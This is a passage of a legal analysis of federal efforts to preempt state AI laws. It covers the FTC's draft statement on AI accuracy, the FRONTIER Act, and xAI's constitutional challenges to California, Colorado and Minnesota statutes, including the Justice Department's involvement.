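Judges are now also less inclined to accept an agency's view of its powers. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, they deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to interpret statutes themselves. About six months later, another appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to rule that the FCC could not regulate broadband providers as telephone-style carriers. An AI model running on a server that users reach through broadband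 fits that category even less well.

### The FTC's proposed statement

The administration's most developed preemption argument about AI comes from the FTC, which enforces the ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices in section 5 of the FTC Act. The order gave the agency until March 11, 2026 to explain when that ban overrides state laws on AI outputs. On July 1 the FTC (2026) announced that its commissioners had voted 2–0 to seek comment on a draft policy statement. Its Federal Register notice, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), calls the statement a proposal and lists no effective date. Comments closed on July 31, and the statement was still a proposal in late November.

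The FTC argues that users expect accurate answers because companies market AI systems as useful and suitable for various tasks. It says a company deceives those users if it secretly steers its system toward some other goal, such as avoiding unequal results between groups. In the FTC's view, a state law that requires such steering therefore conflicts with section 5 and is "impliedly preempted". Its main example is Colorado's AI Act. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that ordinary mistakes don't count, because the agency is concerned with deliberate design choices.

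The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that favors uniform federal AI policy, thinks the argument fails at its first step. Under the FTC's 1983 guidance, deception requires a representation, omission or practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. ICLE reviewed the published terms of six AI providers and found no promise of perfect accuracy. OpenAI's statement that accuracy "will never reach 100%" is typical. ICLE regards Grok's description of itself as "truth-seeking" as puffery, a vague boast that courts don't treat as a factual claim.

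This is a good response to a complaint about wrong answers but a weaker one to a complaint about secret steering, because a warning that a chatbot makes mistakes doesn't tell users that the company has deliberately tilted its answers. Bilal Sayyed, a former director of the FTC's policy planning office, rejects other parts of the draft but agrees that this is a real problem. He writes in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that people who rely on AI for consequential decisions deserve to know if its designers gave it objectives materially different from what users would reasonably expect.

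Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three advocacy groups that filed joint comments, argue that a language model has no accurate default because there is no untouched version from which a company could depart. A system that reads medical scans can be right or wrong about a tumor, but a language model also has to choose among many possible answers, and its developer has already made choices about tone, emphasis and what to refuse when training it to be useful. The argument seems right about a model's behavior as a whole, but it doesn't resolve the FTC's narrower case, in which a company knowingly trains its model to give a false answer to a factual question.

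EPIC takes the opposite view of what consumers expect. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), it argues that they expect companies to obey the law, including state laws, and a hiring or credit system not to discriminate against them.

Keith Fentonmiller complains in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) that the FTC didn't identify a single consumer deceived by steering. He also recalls that in 2004 the agency declined to treat Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" as false advertising, because judging the slogan would have meant judging the news. The lack of examples is awkward for the FTC because it recently undid its settlement with Rytr, an AI writing tool, and JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* took that reversal as a sign that the agency would pursue AI cases only on concrete evidence.

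The FTC also assumes that reducing bias reduces accuracy. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes this. Suppose a company trains a hiring tool on its past decisions, and its managers used to reject good applicants from one group. Correcting the tool makes it worse at predicting what those managers would have done and better at finding good employees. In other cases, equalizing results between groups can reduce accuracy. The effect depends on the system and what it is supposed to predict, so the FTC can't assume a loss of accuracy for every company covered by a state law.

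Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, points to a more basic limit in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (2026). Section 5 covers deception in commerce, and he argues that most chatbot answers are closer to publishing than to selling. The three advocacy groups and ICLE also raise First Amendment objections, which would apply even if the FTC had read section 5 correctly.

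**Whether a state law conflicts with section 5.** The FTC concedes that the FTC Act doesn't expressly override state law. It relies instead on *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), in which the Supreme Court found that the Natural Gas Act left no room for a Michigan law regulating gas companies' finances. ICLE replies that no court has read the FTC Act as similarly reserving consumer protection to the federal government. States have enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside the Act for decades, and courts start by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace state law in areas states have traditionally regulated.

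The remaining ground for preemption is an actual conflict between state and federal law. If a state ordered companies to deceive their customers, the FTC would have a strong argument, as Jung accepts in theory. But in its summary of the proposal, the FTC acknowledges that a company "may be able to avert potential deception" by telling users clearly what its model prioritizes. A company that can do that can obey both laws by adjusting the model as the state requires and disclosing the adjustment. Obeying both would become impossible only if the state also prohibited the disclosure. ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with section 5.

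The FTC could still argue that such a law obstructs the purposes of section 5. That argument is hard to make from a statute that bans deception in general terms and doesn't address AI.

### How much weight the FTC's opinion would carry

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to an FDA declaration that federal drug-labeling rules overrode state lawsuits over inadequate warnings. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, had won such a suit after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug in a risky way and she lost part of her arm. The manufacturer relied partly on the FDA's declaration in its appeal. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that agencies have no special authority to decide whether federal law preempts state law unless Congress delegates it. He said courts should consider an agency's account of how a state law affects the federal scheme, and give it weight according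 to how thorough, consistent and persuasive it is.

In *Wyeth*, the FDA had hurt its case by announcing its position without letting the states comment. The FTC avoided that mistake by inviting comments on its policy statement. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) calls this a "curious step" for a policy statement, normally the least binding kind of agency guidance, but *Wyeth* suggests a sensible reason for it. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) filed a joint comment with counterparts from 20 other jurisdictions.

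A bigger difficulty is consistency with the FTC's past positions. EPIC points out that the FTC spent years urging companies to test their algorithms for bias. In 2023 the agency took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system caused particular harm to Black, Asian, Latino and female customers. The FTC faulted the company for failing to test the accuracy of its matches. Bias and inaccuracy were the same defect in that case, which makes it harder for the agency to argue now that correcting bias means sacrificing accuracy. Under *Loper Bright*, a court could consider the FTC's expertise but would have to interpret section 5 itself.

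A binding regulation would carry more weight, and Jung thinks the FTC would need one to preempt state AI laws. That is too strict, because a state law that truly required deception would conflict with the statute itself. But a regulation could specify which practices are deceptive. To issue one, the FTC would have to publish two rounds of notices, analyze the costs and benefits, probably hold hearings on disputed facts, and show that the deceptive practice is widespread. Jung expects this to take years. Even then, a rule aimed directly at state laws could fail. In *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990), a federal appeals court struck down an FTC rule against state restrictions on opticians and optometrists because a state acting as a sovereign isn't a "person" the FTC can regulate.

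The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), by Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer, opposes much of the FTC's proposal, although Purnell and Thierer share much of the administration's view of the problem. They support federal preemption in principle, think the FTC is right to be concerned about a patchwork of state rules, and see a role for it in dealing with restraints on interstate commerce. But they hold Congress ultimately responsible for a national framework, and they oppose using section 5 to police what algorithms output.

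The draft could influence companies even if its preemption theory never wins in court. On the day of the announcement, Reuters reported that, according to the FTC, complying with Colorado's law could violate federal law (Rozen and Godoy, 2026, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*). A cautious company might then do less to comply with the state law, which EPIC considers the draft's real purpose. It would be safer to comply and disclose, which would satisfy the state and address the FTC's stated concern.

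### What a statute could do

Congress could avoid most of these difficulties by overriding state AI laws directly, giving an agency the power to do so, or attaching a clear condition to future grants. Judges could then interpret the statute's text instead of having to infer a purpose, though any statute would still have to comply with the First Amendment.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan House bill by Obernolte and Trahan, would preempt much less state law than the administration's theories would. According to Broadband Breakfast, section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Like the June draft, the bill would leave in place general laws, as well as rules for the companies and people who use AI. States could still protect minors and set terms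 for their own purchases.

California's SB 53 falls within the first and last of those areas. Whether the clause would displace it could depend on the word "new". SB 53 would survive if "new" means enacted after the federal law, but not if it means any obligation beyond the federal ones. Colorado-style rules for employers that use AI in hiring would mostly survive under either reading.

On November 19, 2026, Trahan published a revision that reverses the original clause. She now proposes "floor preemption", under which stronger state laws would stand and the federal rules would apply where a state has weaker ones or none, as with the federal minimum wage. This would remove much of the threat that the original clause posed to California and New York, but it would also give up most of the uniformity that the administration wants.

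It can also be hard to tell which of two laws is stricter. If the federal law required developers to report a few kinds of accident within three days, and a state law required them to report many more kinds within fifteen days, the federal law would be stricter about timing and the state law about coverage. Unless Congress appoints someone to make that comparison, courts will have to make it one state law at a time.

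## Free speech, equal protection and the two cases the department has entered

xAI has challenged state AI laws under the First Amendment in California, Colorado and Minnesota. The Justice Department joined the Colorado suit and filed its views in the Minnesota one. Its only complaint, in Colorado, makes no free-speech claim. It relies on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, which isn't among the three arguments usually attributed to the administration.

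### Three different speech claims

A state might require a developer to publish facts about its model, require the developer to change the model's answers, or ban certain outputs. Only the first two are compelled speech. A ban on outputs restricts speech, and courts judge it under different precedents.

| What the law does | Example | Likely test |
|---|---|---|
| Requires a company to disclose facts | California's AB 2013 | Lenient, if the facts are uncontroversial and concern the company's own product |
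| Requires a model to answer differently | Colorado's SB 24-205, as xAI reads it | Strict scrutiny if the answers are the developer's speech; much weaker review if the law regulates conduct such as hiring |
| Bans certain outputs | Minnesota's HF 1606 | Strict scrutiny if the ban depends on content, otherwise intermediate; neither for unprotected material such as child sexual abuse images |

Under strict scrutiny, the state must prove that its law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and most laws fail that test. Intermediate scrutiny requires a substantial interest and a law that doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

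### Required disclosures and California's AB 2013

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission, reasoning that an advertiser has little interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about his services. A disclosure requirement is valid under this test if it reasonably relates to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has since applied the test to disclosures with other purposes, such as a notice about radio waves from cell phones.

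*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited the test. California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court ruled that *Zauderer* didn't cover the notice because it concerned the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed centers to say in their advertising that they had no license. Those centers won too, even though the notice stated a fact about themselves, because California had shown only a hypothetical harm and required long notices in as many as 13 languages.

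In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a law that made social media companies report to the state on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny and found the reporting rules probably unconstitutional, because making a company define hate speech for the government forces it to take a position on a political dispute.

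AB 2013 looks more like Ohio's rule than like the one in *X Corp.* because it requires developers to disclose facts about their own products. They must publicly describe their training data, including its sources, when they collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech and destroys trade secrets. The trade-secret argument also matters under *Zauderer*, because a disclosure that reveals a valuable secret might be unduly burdensome.

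Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026, finding that the company had not shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, 2026). The ruling left the law in force but did not finally decide whether it is valid. xAI appealed, and the case was pending in the Ninth Circuit at the end of April, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026).

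California's SB 53 is more vulnerable to a free speech claim than AB 2013. The incident reports it requires are mostly factual, but its published frameworks and risk summaries require a developer to assess how dangerous its own model might be. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that made online businesses assess the risk of exposing children to harmful content. California could reply that the children's rule required companies to judge lawful speech, whereas SB 53 requires them to assess the risk of deaths and large-scale damage. That is a good distinction, but no court has yet ruled on it.

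### Required changes to a model's answers

The best precedent for developers is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be expression, and that a state may not interfere with it to achieve a better balance of views. A developer that trains its chatbot to be blunt, cautious or politically neutral makes similar choices. If the chatbot's answers count as the developer's own speech, a law requiring the developer to change their viewpoint would face strict scrutiny and probably fail.

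Whether AI output counts as speech is unsettled. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined Kagan's opinion, asked in a separate concurrence whether a platform that leaves moderation to an AI tool has made any human expressive choice. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a Florida federal judge declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

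*Moody* also made it harder to strike down a whole law. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had looked at a few applications, such as Facebook's main feed, and had not compared the laws' unconstitutional applications with their legitimate ones. A company challenging an entire AI law now has to make that comparison.

Whether a law regulates speech also depends on how a model's output is used. A law against biased hiring software may change the score the software gives an applicant, but the law is aimed at the hiring decision. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court noted that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without being a regulation of speech.

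### xAI's suit against Colorado

Colorado enacted SB 24-205 in May 2024 and later postponed its effective date to June 30, 2026. The act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and education. Developers and deployers (the businesses that use such systems) had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Developers also had to disclose how they trained their systems and what risks of discrimination they foresaw. Deployers had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact every year and tell consumers when a system helped make a decision about them.

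xAI sued on April 9, 2026. Besides its commerce claims, it argued that the act was too vague, denied equal protection and violated the First Amendment. According to Barnes & Thornburg, the speech claim covered both the disclosures and the model itself, which xAI said it might have to redesign, retrain or constrain to match Colorado's view of fairness.

The claim about the model is hard to reconcile with the act's scope. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI complained of being made to promote the state's views on topics such as racial justice. But a user who asks Grok about racial justice isn't receiving a decision on a job or a mortgage. The act would matter if a bank or an employer used Grok to make such decisions, and there *FAIR* helps the state.

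The department asked to intervene on April 24. Colorado didn't object, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted the request the same day. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the department had never before intervened in a challenge to state AI rules. Three days later, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved an agreement between the parties. Under it, Colorado's attorney general may not penalize or investigate any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. xAI must ask for that injunction within 28 days of the state's adoption of final rules. Cooper and colleagues describe the agreement as protecting xAI, but the wording of Chung's order isn't limited to one company, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) treated it as a general halt to enforcement.

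Governor Jared Polis then signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026), the law requires developers to give deployers documentation, and deployers to notify consumers and make further disclosures to those who receive an unfavorable decision. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes the change as a move from a broad anti-discrimination framework to narrower transparency duties. Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots* reported that the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

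The administration can fairly call this a success, but how much it contributed is uncertain. Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser had both criticized the original act, and legislators had been trying to amend it before xAI sued.

The lawsuit is still open. Chung's order also covers legislation replacing the act, so it applies to the new law. Colorado proposed rules in August and scheduled a hearing for October 26. By November 16, the docket contained no injunction motion from xAI, no answer from Colorado and no ruling on any constitutional claim. xAI's motion wasn't late, because even if Colorado had adopted the rules on the day of the hearing, xAI would have had until November 23 to file.

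xAI can amend its complaint to attack the new notices, although Colorado would have a good *Zauderer* defense for notices that state plain facts. The department has a bigger problem. It sued over discrimination duties that the legislature has since replaced, so its claims may be moot unless it finds something comparable in the new law.

### The equal protection argument

The department's first claim concerns disparate impact, which means that a practice harms one group more than another even if nobody intended it. The argument runs as follows:

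1. SB 24-205 made companies answerable for unintended differences between groups.
2. To avoid liability, a company would monitor results by race and sex and adjust its system until the differences disappeared.
3. When jobs or college places are limited, an adjustment that favors one group takes places from another.
4. Colorado was therefore pushing private companies into discrimination that the state could not lawfully practice itself.

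In the complaint's words, "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

Supreme Court opinions offer support for the third and fourth steps. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court treated admissions as zero-sum and struck down racial preferences. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), it ruled for a mostly white group of New Haven firefighters after the city discarded a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored well enough. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a concurrence that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact laws are consistent with equal protection.

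Colorado has filed no answer, so any account of its defense has to rely on the statute and the precedents. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, and it required reasonable care, not equal results. A company that tested its system and fixed what it reasonably could would have had a defense even if some difference in results remained.

A company can also sometimes fix a disparity without counting people by race. For example, a hiring tool might favor applicants who live near the office, which screens out more Black applicants but doesn't predict who will do the job well. The company can remove distance from the formula and treat every applicant alike. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under federal housing law. It warned against liability based on statistics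 alone and against remedies that amount to quotas, but it approved race-neutral fixes of this kind.

The department's theory would also be hard to confine to Colorado. Federal employment law has recognized disparate-impact claims since 1971, and if courts held that such liability forces unconstitutional discrimination, those claims would be in danger too. The administration might welcome that result, since Trump told agencies in April 2025 to cut back disparate-impact enforcement. A trial judge would probably be reluctant to go that far without clearer direction from the Supreme Court.

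The second claim challenges an exemption in SB 24-205. The law didn't treat a system as discriminatory if a company used it only to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The department argued that this exemption authorized intentional discrimination without the strong justification the Constitution requires.

Its closest precedent is *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967), in which the Court struck down a California constitutional amendment protecting owners who refused to sell or rent to people because of their race. The Court found that the amendment encouraged private discrimination. Colorado could answer that its exemption only limited the reach of one state law. An employer that rejected someone because of race would still violate federal civil rights law. And expanding an applicant pool can mean advertising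 a job in more places, which takes nothing from existing applicants.

The exemption was harder to defend than the duty of care, because it singled out diversity as a permitted purpose and said little about which methods were acceptable. But if a court had struck down the exemption, the rest of the act could have survived.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's HF 1606 bars anyone who controls a website, app or other software from letting people use it to "nudify" a photo or video of an identifiable person. The ban applies only if the result shows an intimate body part that the original didn't and looks real enough that a reasonable viewer would think it belonged to that person. Only one legislator voted against the bill, which took effect on August 1, 2026. Companies risk civil penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue.

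Legislators had heard testimony from three women whose friend had made fake pornography of them and dozens of others. They also received a study estimating that users of a new image-editing tool had made 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office identifies the tool as Grok in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026).

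xAI sued on July 27. It says it already forbids such images and has sued users who evade its filters. Its objection is that the law bans too much. A company is liable even if it tried to prevent the image, and the law contains no exception for people who consent or who edit pictures of themselves, as Fortune (2026) reported. Minnesota's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh, so a realistic edit that put someone in running shorts might count. Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar interviewed for MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026), thought xAI had strong arguments, partly because a company's state of mind is irrelevant to its liability.

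Minnesota's main reply is that xAI isn't the one speaking. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that users make the images and Grok is only a tool, so the law regulates what a product can do. It adds that xAI can't speak for users whose conduct it prohibits. On this view, the law is content-neutral and faces only intermediate scrutiny. The memorandum also relies on *Moody* to argue that xAI must weigh the law's doubtful applications against its many lawful ones, including those involving child sexual abuse material.

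The argument from *Moody* is stronger than the claim of neutrality. Nobody can tell whether an image violates HF 1606 without looking at what it depicts, which is usually the mark of a content-based rule. The law could still survive. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's highest court applied strict scrutiny to the state's revenge-porn law and upheld it. But that law covered only people who shared an image when they knew, or should have known, that the person shown hadn't consented. HF 1606 has no similar limit, and adding one would answer much of xAI's case.

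The department filed a statement of interest on August 18, the day before the hearing. *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry. The department took no position on whether the judge should grant the injunction.

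A state law isn't unconstitutional just because it goes further than federal law. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who publish intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove them on request, while Minnesota targets the tools that make them. The filing is also in tension with the White House's assurance that it wouldn't target state laws protecting children.

On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank denied the injunction. He found that xAI's wait of nearly three months undercut its claim of irreparable harm, and that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" toward the state. He called the constitutional issues complex and, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, did not assess whether xAI was likely to win. The department had not asked for the injunction, so *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) is only partly right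 in calling the ruling a defeat for the department as well.

xAI appealed the same day. Frank refused to suspend the law during the appeal, but on October 2 the Eighth Circuit did so, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). In February the same court had held a delay against a state legislator challenging Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes, but she had waited 16 months. The October order is encouraging for xAI, because courts normally consider the likely outcome before granting such relief. It doesn't decide the speech question, and no ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December.

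The case also produced some evidence on the commerce argument. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that xAI told the court it would suspend features for Minnesota users to avoid fines. A large developer can therefore comply with this kind of rule in one state without retraining its model for everyone.

### The department's right to be in court

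In Colorado, the department relied on 42 U.S.C. 2000h-2, a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that Congress passed during the fight over segregation. It allows the Attorney General to join an existing federal lawsuit that seeks relief from a denial of equal protection based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin, after certifying that the case is of general public importance. If those conditions are met, the judge must grant a timely request, as Domenico noted.

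xAI's equal protection claim gave the government a right to enter the case, which a suit based only on speech or commerce would not have done. That right probably explains much of the department's choice of argument. The Minnesota suit raises only the First Amendment, so the department had no such right there. A different statute, 28 U.S.C. 517, lets the department send lawyers to present the government's interests in any court, and is the usual basis for a statement of interest. Filing one doesn't make the government a party, so it can't appeal if the judge disagrees.

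The public record doesn't firmly tie either filing to the Task Force. The Justice Department (2026) did not mention the Task Force when announcing the Colorado intervention, although the complaint cites Trump's AI policy. The announcement quoted the heads of the Civil Division, which supplies Task Force members, and the Civil Rights Division, which Bondi's memo doesn't list as a source of members. News reports attribute the Minnesota statement to the department as a whole.

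The department would find it harder to sue a state without a company already in court, and how much harder depends on the claim. It can sue to enforce valid federal law against a conflicting state law, as it did in *Arizona*. To claim that a state law burdens commerce, it could cite *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court upheld an injunction the government had won against a rail strike, without relying on a specific statute. How far *Debs* extends is unclear. The Biden administration invoked it against Texas's abortion law in 2021. The Supreme Court took that case but dismissed it without deciding whether the government could sue.

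Speech claims have the weakest legal basis. Free-speech rights belong to the companies and their users, and Congress has passed no general statute letting the department enforce those rights against a state. In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), a federal appeals court threw out the department's suit over police abuse because Congress had not authorized it to sue for violations of residents' constitutional rights. To challenge a disclosure law like AB 2013 on speech grounds, the department would therefore do best to support a developer that has already sued.
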